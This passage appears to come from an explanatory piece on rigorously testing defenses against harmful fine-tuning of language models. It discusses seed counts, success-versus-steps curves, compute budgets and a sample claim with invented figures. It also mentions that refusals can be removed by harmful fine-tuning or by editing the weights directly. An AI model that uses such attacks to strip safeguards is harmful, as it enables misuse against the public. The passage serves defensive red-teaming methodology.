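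Five seeds are a reasonable start but may be too few. An attack that works a quarter of the time has a 24 percent chance of failing in all five runs, but only a 6 percent chance of failing in all ten if ten are run. Developers should report the most harmful run in which the model stays capable, along with the average.

No test can cover every possible attack length. Zloczower and colleagues adopt an older recommendation from research on attacks against image classifiers to plot the attack's success against its number of steps and check that doubling the steps does not increase it. If success is still rising, the test stopped too soon, though a flat curve does not prove that the defense would withstand a longer attack.

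A well-supported claim might read as follows, with invented numbers:

> We attacked the model at harmful-data ratios of p = 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, with up to 10,000 distinct harmful examples and 20,000 steps. We tried 40 training settings at each ratio and repeated the strongest with ten seeds. Two of the harmful datasets covered kinds of harm that we had not used to build the defense. Among attacked models that were still fluent and kept at least 90 percent of their general capability when measured, the highest StrongREJECT score was 0.15. The same search on the undefended model reached 0.85 within 50 steps.

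Trying every setting with every seed would take 1,600 attacks on the defended model. Searching first with one seed and then repeating only the strongest attack at each ratio takes about 200. That is a lot of computation for a small research group, especially at 20,000 steps per run, but modest for a company about to release a large model. A group that can't run that many attacks can test fewer conditions and make a narrower claim.

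Even a defense that meets this standard might not make a model safe to release, because people can also remove refusals by editing the weights directly, without training.
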